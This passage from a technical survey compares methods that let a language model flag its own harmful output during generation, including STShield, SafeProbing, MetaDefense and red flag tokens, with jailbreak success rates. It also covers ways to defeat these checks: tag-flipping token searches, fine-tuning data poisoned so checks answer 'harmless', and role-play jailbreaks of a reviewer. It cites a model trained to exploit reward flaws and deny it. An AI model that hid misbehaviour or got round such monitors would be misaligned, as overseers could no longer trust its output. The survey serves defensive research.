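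A broader test used 666 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. For Vicuna v1.5, average attack success fell from 44.7% to 28.9%. It fell from 34.6% to 1.4% for illegal activity and from 38.2% to 1.2% for malware, but rose from 38.3% to 75.0% for health advice and from 45.9% to 68.8% for financial advice. The model had not learned that health and financial advice were off limits, and its training had apparently made it more willing to answer. When the team added examples of the missing topics to the first stage, the average fell to 10.0%. A developer can therefore use the tag to enforce rules about things other than harm, but has to supply examples of what those rules forbid.

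The willingness to answer helps with harmless requests. Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. After Self-Guard training, it gave instructions, and it refused fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest. Its scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 1% of their original values.

Self-Guard also did much better than the external filters of 2023. On questions in the harmful areas, it cut attack success by 47.2 points for Vicuna v1.1 and 40.4 for v1.5, while the best of the other filters cut it by about 8. Current guard models would be harder to beat. The trained Vicuna v1.1 also worked as an outside guard for GPT-3.5, cutting attack success by 42.9 points. This suggests that training can help a model judge another model's text, which the untrained Llama 2 did badly in the LLM Self Defense tests.

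Safety depends entirely on the tag, so an attacker might search for a string of tokens that makes the harmless tag more likely. To prevent this, the team proposes replacing the tags with codes that only the developer knows, such as "5678" for harmless. Attack success stayed between 4.70% and 5.75% with different tags. These tests used ordinary jailbreaks, so they show that the model can learn arbitrary tags, but not that secret tags stop an attacker who targets them. The codes would also leak if a user got the model to repeat an instruction that contained them.

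### One token after the end

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shortens the label to one token. Self-Guard trains on harmful answers collected in advance, whereas STShield attacks the model during training to elicit harmful answers and teaches it to label whatever it then writes.

The model writes its answer and then an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. The next token is the verdict, "safe" or "harm". If an answer reaches the length limit, the system adds the end-of-sequence token and then reads the verdict, which avoids Self-Guard's missing-tag problem. If the verdict is "harm", the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

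The training objective is the sum of two losses. For an ordinary prompt $x$, let $y$ be the answer of the original model, $e$ the end-of-sequence token and $\oplus$ the joining of two pieces of text. The first loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}} = -\sum_x \log p_{\theta'}(y \oplus e \oplus \text{safe} \mid x)$$

This training teaches the model, whose new weights are $\theta'$, to keep answering ordinary prompts as before and to label those answers safe. The team used 1,000 prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations.

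The second loss uses 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a set of test requests. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Training attacks these vectors directly, which is faster than searching for a jailbreak in words. With $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a harmful instruction and $y^*$ for a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

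$$-\log p_{\theta'}(y^* \oplus e \oplus \text{safe} \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

The attack thus tries to make the model comply and call the result safe. After eight steps of this search, the model answers the altered prompt. An automatic judge then sets the correct verdict $d$ to "harm" if the attack worked and "safe" if it didn't, and the model learns from its own answer with that verdict attached:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_x \log p_{\theta'}(y \oplus e \oplus d \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

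Here $y$ is the answer to the altered prompt. Both losses are necessary. Without the first, the system answered none of the ordinary test prompts, and without the second it was no safer than the original model.

The judge in training only checks for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". In effect, "harm" means that the model did not visibly refuse a harmful instruction. The main test uses the same rule, which favours STShield. For Llama 2, a GPT-4 judge gives a second opinion:

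| Attack | Vicuna 13B, refusal phrases | Llama 2 7B Chat, refusal phrases | Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG (a model generates strings of odd tokens) | 100% → 30% | 100% → 12% | 50% → 0% |
| AdvPrompter (a model generates readable additions) | 100% → 34% | 98% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| PAIR (a model keeps rewriting the request) | 36% → 18% | 18% → 2% | 6% → 0% |
| TAP (like PAIR, with branching attempts) | 28% → 22% | 18% → 2% | 12% → 2% |
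| LLM-Fuzzer (varied role-play templates) | 78% → 28% | 6% → 10% | 22% → 6% |

Each entry gives attack success without a defence and then with STShield. AmpleGCG's 100% falls to 50% when GPT-4 judges the answers, so half of those successes avoided refusal phrases without giving a proper harmful answer. The results, each based on 50 instructions, are also noisy. TAP's success against Vicuna rose from 28% to 58% when Llama Guard filtered the answers. A filter can't make a fixed set of answers more harmful, so the answers must have differed considerably between runs. The reductions for AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter are large enough to be convincing despite this noise, but TAP's drop from 28% to 22% is too small.

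On 805 ordinary prompts, the share of answers without a refusal phrase was 91.4% with STShield and 89.7% without it. Wang and colleagues report no comparable result for harmless questions that look dangerous, which would probably cause most of the false alarms. The answers got slightly worse, with scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions marked out of ten, falling from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama 2.

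Labeling takes little time because the model can reuse its key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the text it has already processed. It added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to an average request time of about 1.8 seconds. Llama Guard, a separate model that has to process the text from scratch, added 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. Both delays are small, so the more useful saving may be the memory that a second model would occupy.

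### Separate adapters for checking and correcting

STShield's lower MT-Bench scores suggest a drawback of using the same weights to write and label answers, since training the model to label also changes how it writes. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* by using LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that can be switched on and off. One adapter, the router, identifies the kind of harm in an answer. Six others, called aligners, each correct one kind: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence, or harm in general.

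An ordinary adapter replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices, and applies the change to the whole text. The adapted model therefore can't reuse the base model's key-value cache and has to process the conversation again. Campbell and colleagues use activated LoRA, which keeps $W_0$ for everything before a special phrase and uses $W_0 + AB$ only from that phrase on. Each token's cache entry depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the existing entries remain valid.

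After the base model answers, the system adds the router's activation phrase, and the router returns a category instead of text. If the router finds no harm, the original answer can go through. Otherwise the system replaces the router's phrase with the one for the matching aligner. The aligner's prompt contains the user's message, the answer, and instructions to judge whether the answer is harmful under a given definition and to return a corrected version, or an empty string if nothing is wrong.

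Each training example consists of a prompt, a harmful response, a safe response and a label for the type of harm. The roughly 86,000 examples come from three public safety datasets: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. The guard model Granite Guardian supplied the harm labels. The safe response serves as the "correction", but it is a response to the same prompt rather than an edited version of the harmful response, so an aligner may learn to write a new answer more than to repair the old one.

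In Campbell and colleagues' procedure, the base model finishes its response before the router runs, and the training pairs also contain whole responses. The adapters therefore start after the answer is complete, though still partway through the sequence of tokens. The paper describes them as activating "mid-sequence" and making corrections "during generation", which could wrongly suggest that they check unfinished answers.

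The router's F1 was above 80% across the harm categories, even with a base model of 2 billion parameters. But the correct labels came from Granite Guardian, so the score partly measures agreement with another model. All three test sets are safety data, so they barely test for false alarms on everyday answers.

A Llama 70B judge compared each corrected answer with the harmful original. On SafeRLHF, the full 2-billion-parameter system won 76% of comparisons for sexual content and 94% for social bias. The untrained Granite model of the same size, prompted to make the correction, won 93% and 100%. Aligners tested without the router matched the prompted model's win rates, so routing mistakes probably explain the full system's lower ones. On this evidence, the adapters' advantage is speed, not better corrections. In five-turn conversations, the delay before the first token stayed constant, while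 with ordinary adapters it grew with the length of the conversation.

Reusing the cache may also make the check less accurate. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to review a model's finished answers, and compared adapters that reused the cache with one that reprocessed the conversation. They tested them on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. The adapter that reprocessed the conversation was right 96.0% of the time, averaged over bad and clean answers. Those that reused the cache were right 84.8% and 87.3% of the time, depending on the training data. The team trained each version only once, and hidden reward exploitation is a different target from harmful advice. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify making the same comparison for a harm-checking adapter, since Campbell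 and colleagues compare the two kinds of adapter only on speed.

### Rewarding an honest report

The systems above learn by imitating labels about harm or a similar content rule. Confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), uses rewards and covers misbehaviour more broadly. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it did anything wrong. The reward for the report depends on the report's honesty and is independent of the reward for the answer.

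Rewarding the answer and the confession separately is meant to remove the incentive to hide a fault. If admitting a broken rule lowered the reward for the answer, training could teach the model to break the rule and not admit it. With separate rewards, a confession about a bad answer can still receive full reward. SDGO, by contrast, uses the model's verdict to set the reward for its answers, which works only while the verdicts are honest. According to Dietz and colleagues, confession training missed few cases of misbehaviour, though it trains the same weights that produce the answers and so could in theory affect their quality.

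Some evidence suggests that a habit of admitting faults carries over to new situations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to confess factual errors and found that the models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. However, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that, under reinforcement learning, a model's tendency to report its failed attempts is unstable when training is repeated, so a developer couldn't assume that a retrained model would confess as reliably as the last one.

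Dietz and colleagues' reviewer sometimes described the misbehaviour correctly in its written report and then passed the answer anyway, so a system that reads only the final verdict can miss problems the report describes. The reviewer never passed a harmful answer in 30 attacks aimed only at the main model. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer as well, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with role-play about hypnosis. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review prompt stopped 50 further attempts against Qwen3 32B, but similar changes did not help Gemma 3 27B.

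### The cost of waiting for the end

Labeling an answer after its last token doesn't save any of the computation used to write a harmful answer. If a 600-token answer turns harmful at token 30, the model still writes the remaining 570 tokens before the filter discards the whole answer. The timings for STShield and the activated adapters measure only the time the check adds. Campbell and colleagues' system uses more computation on a harmful answer than an unprotected model would, because an aligner then writes a second answer.

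Streaming is a bigger problem because tokens go straight to the screen, so the user can read or copy the answer before the label arrives. Holding back a 600-token answer until the label is ready would leave the screen blank for 12 seconds at 50 tokens per second, even for users with harmless questions. The delay matters less when another program requested the answer and needs all of it before continuing, so a final label is a reasonable choice in that case.

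A developer who wants the verdict sooner can train the model to signal mid-answer, as with red flag tokens, or try reading a final label early. STShield comes close to early reading with its rule for answers that hit the length limit. In one published example, a jailbroken answer breaks off mid-word and still gets the verdict "harm". A service could add the end-of-sequence token every 30 tokens, read the verdict, remove the added token and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues don't test this, and false alarms could be a serious problem, as they were for WildGuard when Yu and colleagues ran it sentence by sentence.

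## SafeProbing: training a model's reaction to a fixed disclaimer

A jailbroken model sometimes writes out harmful instructions and then warns that following them would be illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the model detects the harm while it is writing. The paper's method, SafeProbing, adds the start of a disclaimer partway through the answer and measures how much probability the model assigns to the rest of the disclaimer.

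### Scoring a phrase the user never sees

At each checkpoint the system takes the query and the partial response and appends "Note that this is". It then reads the probability that the model gives to each token of "illegal and unethical". If $s$ is the added opening and $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the tokens of the final phrase, the score is their average negative log-probability, or loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i \mid x, y_{\le t}, s, d_{<i})$$

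A low loss means the model assigns the disclaimer a high probability, so here a low score indicates harm. The disclaimer is only for scoring, and the answer continues without it.

The system stops the answer if the loss falls below 2.0. Since $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, that corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.14 (a geometric average, because the formula averages logarithms). If the phrase takes three tokens, its total probability at the threshold is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%. So the model needn't be likely to write the disclaimer, and the score is not a probability of harm. The disclaimer only has to be much less surprising than it would be after harmless text, as these scores from four answers show:

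| Answer | Loss at successive points |
|---|---|
| Guide to identity theft | 4.37, 0.16, 0.07, 0.23, 5.29 |
| Tutorial on hacking databases | 8.63, 4.14, 1.85, 0.37, 0.62, 5.91, 6.49 |
| Calculation of overtime pay | 9.50, 9.90, 10.01, 8.54 |
| Advice on an acne treatment | 8.93, 7.92, 9.54, 9.41 |

Both harmful answers open with a polite introduction, where the loss is still high. It drops sharply once the instructions begin and rises again when the answer closes with remarks about prevention or responsible use. Unlike a boundary-detection label, the loss can return to a high value after harm has appeared, because it reflects how well a disclaimer would fit at that point in the answer. A single reading can therefore miss earlier harm, so the system relies on catching the lowest value.

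Zhao and colleagues chose the disclaimer's wording by comparing four phrases on answers that the AutoDAN attack drew from Qwen2.5 7B. The mean of the lowest losses was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". They treated the phrase with the lowest figure as the best detector. But a phrase can have a low loss simply because models write it often. A good detector also needs a high loss after harmless text, which they did not measure in this comparison.

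Using two opposing phrases would reduce the problem. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for queries. It appends typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers, then subtracts the average log-probability of the helpful openings from that of the refusals. Anything that makes every opening less likely lowers both averages, so its effect largely cancels out. An automatic search selects the openings using a few dozen labelled prompts, and the model needs no training.

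Averaged over five datasets, this method's F1 ranged from 78.6% to 86.1% across eight models. Asking the same models directly whether a prompt was harmful gave 82.9% to 86.7%. The two approaches scored almost the same for Qwen2.5 7B (83.4% and 83.2%), but the direct question did much better for Qwen3 32B (85.9% against 78.6%). A SafeProbing equivalent might compare "illegal and unethical" with "legal and harmless" at each checkpoint.

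### Training the reaction

In the original models, the losses for harmful and harmless answers overlap. Zhao and colleagues separate them further by training a LoRA adapter on a small set of examples. The set contains 600 answers from SafeRLHF, each labelled $l = 1$ for harmful or $l = 0$ for harmless, plus 200 ordinary answers and 100 refusals, all labelled 0. The refusals are useful because they often mention that something is illegal, and the model should learn not to treat that as harm.

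A loss can be any positive number, whereas the label is 0 or 1. The training therefore converts the loss with the function

$$f(\mathcal{L}) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta \mathcal{L}}}$$

which equals 1 when the loss is zero and approaches 0 as the loss grows. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. The training then minimises the squared error over $N$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(\mathcal{L}_i) - l_i\right)^2$$

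Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ covers the whole disclaimer, including "Note that this is", so the model also learns whether a disclaimer should start at all.

For Qwen, $\beta$ is 0.5, so $f$ maps a loss of 2 to about 0.54, roughly halfway between the labels, and a loss of 6 to about 0.09. A harmless answer with a loss of 6 is already close to its target, and the gradient of the squared error pushes its loss upwards only about a twenty-fifth as hard as it would at a loss of 2. The training uses $f$ because simply maximising the disclaimer's loss on harmless answers would keep changing the model long after those answers were clearly separated from the harmful ones.

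Because of the flattening, however, a harmful answer with a loss of 10 gets only about a fourteenth of the correction that one with a loss of 2 gets, even though it is a serious mistake. The method can sharpen a judgement the model already partly makes, but it's poorly suited to teaching the model about harm it doesn't recognise.

The full objective adds a regularising term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

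$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary next-token loss on 100 general instruction-following examples, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. With so few labelled answers, the adapter could fit them by distorting the model's general use of language, and this term discourages that. The trained copy never writes the answers, so the term doesn't need to protect their quality.

### Random checkpoints

In use, the original model writes the answer and the tuned copy scores it at a randomly chosen 20% of the tokens. The system stops and returns a fixed refusal the first time the loss falls below 2.0.

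If each token is selected independently with a 20% chance, a check comes every five tokens on average, and a 300-token answer gets about 60 checks. The chance that a given stretch of 20 tokens contains no check is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If the system samples 5% of tokens instead, that chance rises to about 36%. Evenly spaced checks would rule out long gaps, while random ones would make it harder for an attacker to fit the harmful part between two checks. The experiments vary the number of checks but not their spacing, so they don't show which spacing is better.

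Checks at 5% of tokens were nearly as effective as checks at 20%, probably because harmful instructions usually span many tokens. Phan and colleagues found something similar when they varied the interval between checks in Progressive Self-Reflection. A check every 16 tokens gave a reasonable balance between safety and speed.

### Results

The main tests use Qwen2.5 7B, which has relatively strong safety training, and Mistral 7B, which has weak safety training. Defence success is an average over seven attacks (AutoDAN, IFSJ, PAIR, REDA, ReNeLLM, DRA and AutoDAN-Turbo). Llama Guard 3 classifies the answers as harmful or not. The self-evaluation baseline is LLM Self Defense, which asks the model about its finished answer.

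| Model and measure | No defence | Self-evaluation | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, defence success | 31.0% | 80.1% | 95.1% |
| Mistral, defence success | 12.3% | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen, rating of general answers (out of 5) | 4.64 | 4.51 | 4.63 |
| Mistral, rating of general answers (out of 5) | 4.38 | 4.12 | 4.33 |

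SafeProbing's advantage over self-evaluation is large for Qwen and modest for Mistral. Much of Qwen's gap comes from DRA, where self-evaluation reached 41.3% and SafeProbing reached 95.6%. A second judge, GPT-4.1, broadly agreed with Llama Guard. On a 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4.1's harmfulness ratings for three of the attacks on Qwen fell from 4.6–4.9 to 1.3–1.8.

SafeProbing did less well on the plainly worded requests in HEx-PHI than on most of the jailbreaks, with defence success of 91.0% for Qwen and 89.0% for Mistral. This may be because HEx-PHI includes requests, such as those for tailored financial advice, that a developer may want to block but that few people would call illegal and unethical. DRA also remained a problem for other models. In a smaller test, SafeProbing stopped 75% of DRA attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 69% on Qwen3 8B and 61% on GLM-4 9B. It stopped at least 96% of each of the other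 three attacks on Llama and at least 92% on the other two models.

SafeProbing raised fairly few false alarms. Of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, it refused 18 with Qwen (about 7%) and 11 with Mistral (about 4%). Backtranslation, which has the model guess the request behind an answer and then checks that guess, refused 37 and 57. RobustAligned, which deletes random parts of the prompt and tests whether the model still answers, refused 165 and 193. SafeProbing's ratings on general answers also barely changed, which suggests few false alarms because the original model writes the text and SafeProbing can make an answer worse only by stopping it.

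### Whether the model is still judging itself

Without any training, SafeProbing is a pure self-monitor, because the same weights write the answer and react to the disclaimer. Zhao and colleagues tested this version on AutoDAN-Turbo, DRA and ReNeLLM:

| Model and version | Threshold | Average defence success | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 |
| Qwen, untrained | 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 |
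| Qwen, trained | 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 |
| Mistral, untrained | 2.0 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Mistral, untrained | 2.5 | 93.1% | 51 |
| Mistral, trained | 2.0 | 97.8% | 11 |

Most of the protection therefore comes from a judgement the models could already make, and the training mainly reduces false alarms. For Qwen, the trained version matched the defence success of the untrained one at a threshold of 2.5, with fewer than half the refusals.

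The trained version is a little further from self-judgement because its scores come from the original weights plus the adapter, so they measure the reaction of a slightly different model. It still shares the original model's knowledge and probably many of its blind spots. But the developer can adjust the scoring without changing how the original model writes its answers, which wasn't possible with STShield.

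A second copy takes less memory than a second model because both copies can share one set of base weights. Adapters typically add less than 1% to the parameters, as Campbell and colleagues note. But if the tuned copy uses a standard adapter, it needs its own key-value cache. An activated adapter that switched on at "Note that this is" could share the cache of the copy that writes the answer, perhaps with the loss of accuracy that Dietz and colleagues found.

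On ordinary requests to Qwen, checking 20% of tokens made answers take 1.48 times as long, compared with 1.30 times for self-evaluation. Checking 5% reduced this to 1.12 times. These delays affect harmless users, who wait for the complete answer. For harmful requests, stopping early could save more time than the checks take.

### Why checking midway worked better

The same tuned copy caught far fewer harmful answers when it scored only the finished text:

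| Model and attack | No defence | End only | 5% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Mistral, AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2% | 86.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Mistral, ReNeLLM | 0.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Mistral, DRA | 15.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

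When AutoDAN-Turbo attacked Qwen, the final check stopped only about 3% of the answers that would otherwise have been harmful. In the identity-theft example, Qwen's answer ended with a paragraph about protecting people, which made the disclaimer seem out of place, and this may be why the check rarely worked. Mistral may add such endings less often, which would explain why its final checks worked better.

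All the columns use the same threshold, which favours frequent checks. An end-only check has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so it could use a looser threshold without raising more false alarms than frequent checks do. That probably wouldn't close the gap, though, because in plots for the original Qwen, the losses of harmful and harmless answers overlap much more at the end than at their lowest point during writing.

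The end-only results also show that the disclaimer isn't especially good at detecting harm in a complete text. Self-evaluation, which also uses only the finished answer, beat the end-only disclaimer in five of these six cases, all but DRA on Qwen. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because self-evaluation had more false alarms on ordinary requests, judging by the answer ratings. But it's still unclear how much of SafeProbing's success comes from the disclaimer and how much from checking every few tokens. Asking Phan and colleagues' question, "harmless or harmful", at the same checkpoints would help to separate the two.

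### Labels for whole answers, scores for partial ones

SafeRLHF's labels apply to whole answers, and training adds the disclaimer after the answer ends. In use, the tuned copy scores text that can break off anywhere, often mid-sentence. Li and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a training-inference gap and say it is why ordinary guard models perform poorly on incomplete answers.

One advantage of this mismatch is that SafeProbing doesn't teach the model that "Certainly!" is illegal and unethical, because it never copies a harmful label onto the opening words of an answer. The loss of 8.63 at the start of the hacking tutorial is what a boundary detector should produce. However, the training doesn't show the model where the harm begins. The score is useful midway through an answer only because the model's existing reaction, which the training strengthens at the end of an answer, carries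 over to earlier points.

For these two models it evidently does carry over, but the training may be strengthening the reaction in the wrong place. The tuned Qwen recognised 79% of the harmful answers among finished validation answers similar to the training data, but only 3% at the end of AutoDAN-Turbo answers. The training sequences were at most 256 tokens long, and long jailbreak answers with reassuring endings are a different kind of text. Training on answers cut off at the harmful passage would match the task more closely, though someone would first have to mark where that passage is.

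Zhao and colleagues also chose $\beta$ using a single check per answer, although in actual use the method repeats the check. They looked for a value that let the model recognise many harmful validation answers from their finished text with few false alarms. With $\beta$ at 0.5, Qwen flagged none of the harmless answers. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 would have increased recognition to 91%, with seven false alarms. The XSTest counts are the better guide because they include the repeated checks.

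### Training on truncated answers

Three months before SafeProbing appeared, *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) had trained a model on cut-off answers to counter a different threat. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer can include harmful examples that undo its safety training. MetaDefense therefore trains the model, before customers get it, to recognise harm when prompted.

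SafeProbing uses two fixed prompts. After the query, the system adds "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%", and the model learns to continue with the right word. The training also cuts each answer at a random token and inserts the same question about "this response", followed by the verdict and the rest of the answer. The data consist of 2,500 harmful queries with harmful answers, 2,500 harmful queries with refusals, and 5,000 harmless queries with their answers.

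Each cut answer gets the label of the whole answer, a shortcut that SafeProbing avoids. Over many examples, the model effectively learns how often training answers with a similar beginning turned out to be harmful, rather than how likely its own continuation is to be harmful. Suppose the cut comes before the first token of an answer to a harmful query. Half of the training answers to such queries are harmful and half are refusals, so the best prediction is a 50% chance of harm, even if the model being monitored would refuse 95% of the time.

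As in Self-Guard, the training loss also covers the answers themselves, so the model practises writing harmful text.

In use, the model refuses if it thinks "harmful" more probable than "harmless" after the query. Otherwise it writes $k$ tokens before the next check, where

$$k = 32 \times p(\text{harmless})$$

A less confident verdict brings the next check forward. The model continues only if "harmless" is the more probable word, so $k$ always lies between 16 and 32 if the two words share nearly all the probability. The model writes and judges with the same weights, so the checks can reuse the cache, and they added only about 4% to the time for school mathematics problems.

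Jiang and Pan then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, using attack wordings that the provider's training hadn't included except for the direct requests. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B:

| Checks | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| Partial response only | 25.1% | 10.4% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
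| Query only | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

The query check accounts for nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and checking the partial response as well lowers attack success by at most 1.5 percentage points. This may be partly because MetaDefense, when it flags a response midway, returns the text written so far with a safety reminder. A judge can still find that text harmful, whereas SafeProbing replaces it with a refusal. The whole-answer labels may also have made the midway verdicts less accurate, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

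The queries were also easy to tell apart, because the harmless ones were mathematics problems, film-review sentences and news items. The query check wrongly flagged at most 1.38% of them. Harmless questions about poisons would be much harder to classify. On the same data, a separate classifier that read only the query did slightly better than MetaDefense on all four attack wordings for Llama 2, so the main gain from combining writer and judge was halving the memory, from 52.6 to 26.3 gigabytes.

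The customer trains the same weights that are used to judge the answers, so an attacker can also try to corrupt those judgments. Jiang and Pan tested fine-tuning data that contained phrases such as "This is a harmless response", and attack success stayed at or below 0.2% on Qwen2.5 3B. A customer who knew the exact check prompts could go further and upload harmful examples in which each prompt is followed by "harmless". SafeProbing's tuned copy would be less vulnerable to this attack if the provider kept its weights separate from the customer's model.

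## Training a model to emit a signal token where harm begins

SafeProbing and MetaDefense both insert extra text into an unfinished answer and read the model's response to it. That text may be unnecessary, because a model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, and a developer can train it to use one of those tokens to signal harm. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict a "red flag" token when an answer is harmful or about to become harmful. The provider reads the token's probability before sending the next piece of text. This takes no second pass through the model, and unlike STShield's single token, the signal is available before the answer ends.

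The team used models whose vocabularies include reserved tokens that ordinary text never contains, and made one of these the signal for where harm begins. Users can't type it, and the provider can filter it out of streamed text.

The closest forerunner is *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), in which the model starts each answer with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a response. This lets a provider calibrate how often the model refuses. But the model emits the token before it writes any of the answer, so the token can't depend on what the model goes on to write.

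### Three losses

The training data pair harmful queries with harmful answers, and harmless queries with harmless answers. For each harmful answer $y$ to a query $x$, the training program draws a random position $i$ and inserts the red flag token, $r$, just before the token at that position. The first loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_{<j})$$

This term raises the flag's probability at every position from $k$ to $i$, where $k$ is a minimum offset that can exempt the first few tokens. It is the only term that trains the model to detect harm.

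The second loss applies to the rest of the harmful answer, after the flag. With $p_0$ for the original model, it is

$$D_{\text{after}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i}, r)\,\big\|\,p_0(y_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The training penalises the model if the flag changes how the answer continues. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted the flag to be only a signal, with the provider deciding what to do about it. Some other methods change the continuation on purpose. For example, one from 2024 trains the model to write a reset token and then a refusal.

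The third loss compares the two models on harmless pairs:

$$D_{\text{benign}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

This keeps ordinary answers as they were. It also keeps the flag's probability close to zero on harmless text, because the original model almost never predicts a reserved token and the divergence penalises the trained model for predicting one.

The full objective is $8D_{\text{benign}} + D_{\text{after}} + 3\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}}$. None of its terms makes a harmful answer more likely than it was in the original model, which is an advantage over Self-Guard and MetaDefense.

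The team also wanted the flag to carry information about the text before it. Half of the time, when computing the second loss, the training program hides the query and the earlier part of the answer from the tokens after the flag. Information about the earlier text can then reach those tokens only through the flag's hidden state.

### Where the training puts the flag

The training answers have no labels showing where the harm begins. The position $i$ is random, and every trained position in a harmful answer has the same target, whether or not any harm has appeared by then. Kavumba and colleagues criticise this kind of whole-answer labelling. It makes the flag closer to a rough forecast of harm than to a marker of where harm begins.

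If $k$ is zero, the earliest trained position falls between the query and the first word of the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's judgment depend quite strongly on the prompt, and that the flag's probability then rises in refusals too. Their remedy is the minimum offset $k$, which they set to 16 tokens for Mistral and zero for Phi-3.5. For Llama, one version of their settings lists zero and another lists 16. They tried applying the first loss only at position $i$, but got better results by including the earlier positions.

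The distribution of $i$ determines how much training each part of the answer gets. The team compared two options and chose a geometric distribution, which favours early positions, over a uniform one. Suppose the geometric draw stops at each position with a 10% chance. The first eligible position then enters the first loss every time, the position ten tokens later enters it 35% of the time, and the position 50 tokens later only 0.5% of the time. With a uniform draw over 100 positions, that last figure would be 50%. The geometric distribution leaves more of the answer for the second loss, but the model gets very little practice with the flag deep inside an answer.

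### Setting the sensitivity

A provider can adjust the flag in two ways. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_v$ for each token $v$ and then converts the logits into probabilities. The provider can add a constant $b$ to the flag's logit:

$$p_b(r) = \frac{e^{z_r + b}}{e^{z_r + b} + \sum_{v \ne r} e^{z_v}}$$

Adding a bias $b$ to the flag token's logit multiplies the odds of the flag by $e^b$, so a bias of 6.9 turns a probability of 0.1% into one of about 50%. The provider then waits for the model to write the flag. Since the model draws its tokens at random, the same harmful passage might get a flag on one run and not on the next.

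The alternative is to leave the logits alone and raise an alarm whenever the flag's probability exceeds a threshold, whichever token the model writes. Xhonneux and colleagues chose this because it worked well and was simpler. Their thresholds were 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral 7B. The flag's probability is not the probability of harm, and training pushes it towards zero on harmless text, so a threshold of 0.1% need not be oversensitive. The check runs at every token, so a long answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

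### Results under attack

The team trained all three models with LoRA adapters. For each harmful prompt in HarmBench's training set, they used the original refusals and 32 harmful answers, which they obtained by removing the direction associated with refusal from a model's hidden states. They also used 5,000 samples from Alpaca as harmless data. They tested the models on 159 other HarmBench requests and 159 harmless prompts. They counted a defence as successful if GPT-4o classified the answer as a refusal or if the flag crossed its threshold.

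They compared the red flag token with two other trained defences. One was continuous adversarial training, which attacks the model's embeddings during training, as STShield does, and teaches it to refuse anyway. The other was a red flag token that always came first in the answer, an adaptation of *Refusal Tokens*. The team plotted the success rates, and they describe the results as follows:

| Attack | Red flag token's performance |
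|---|---|
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer) | Nearly perfect on all three models |
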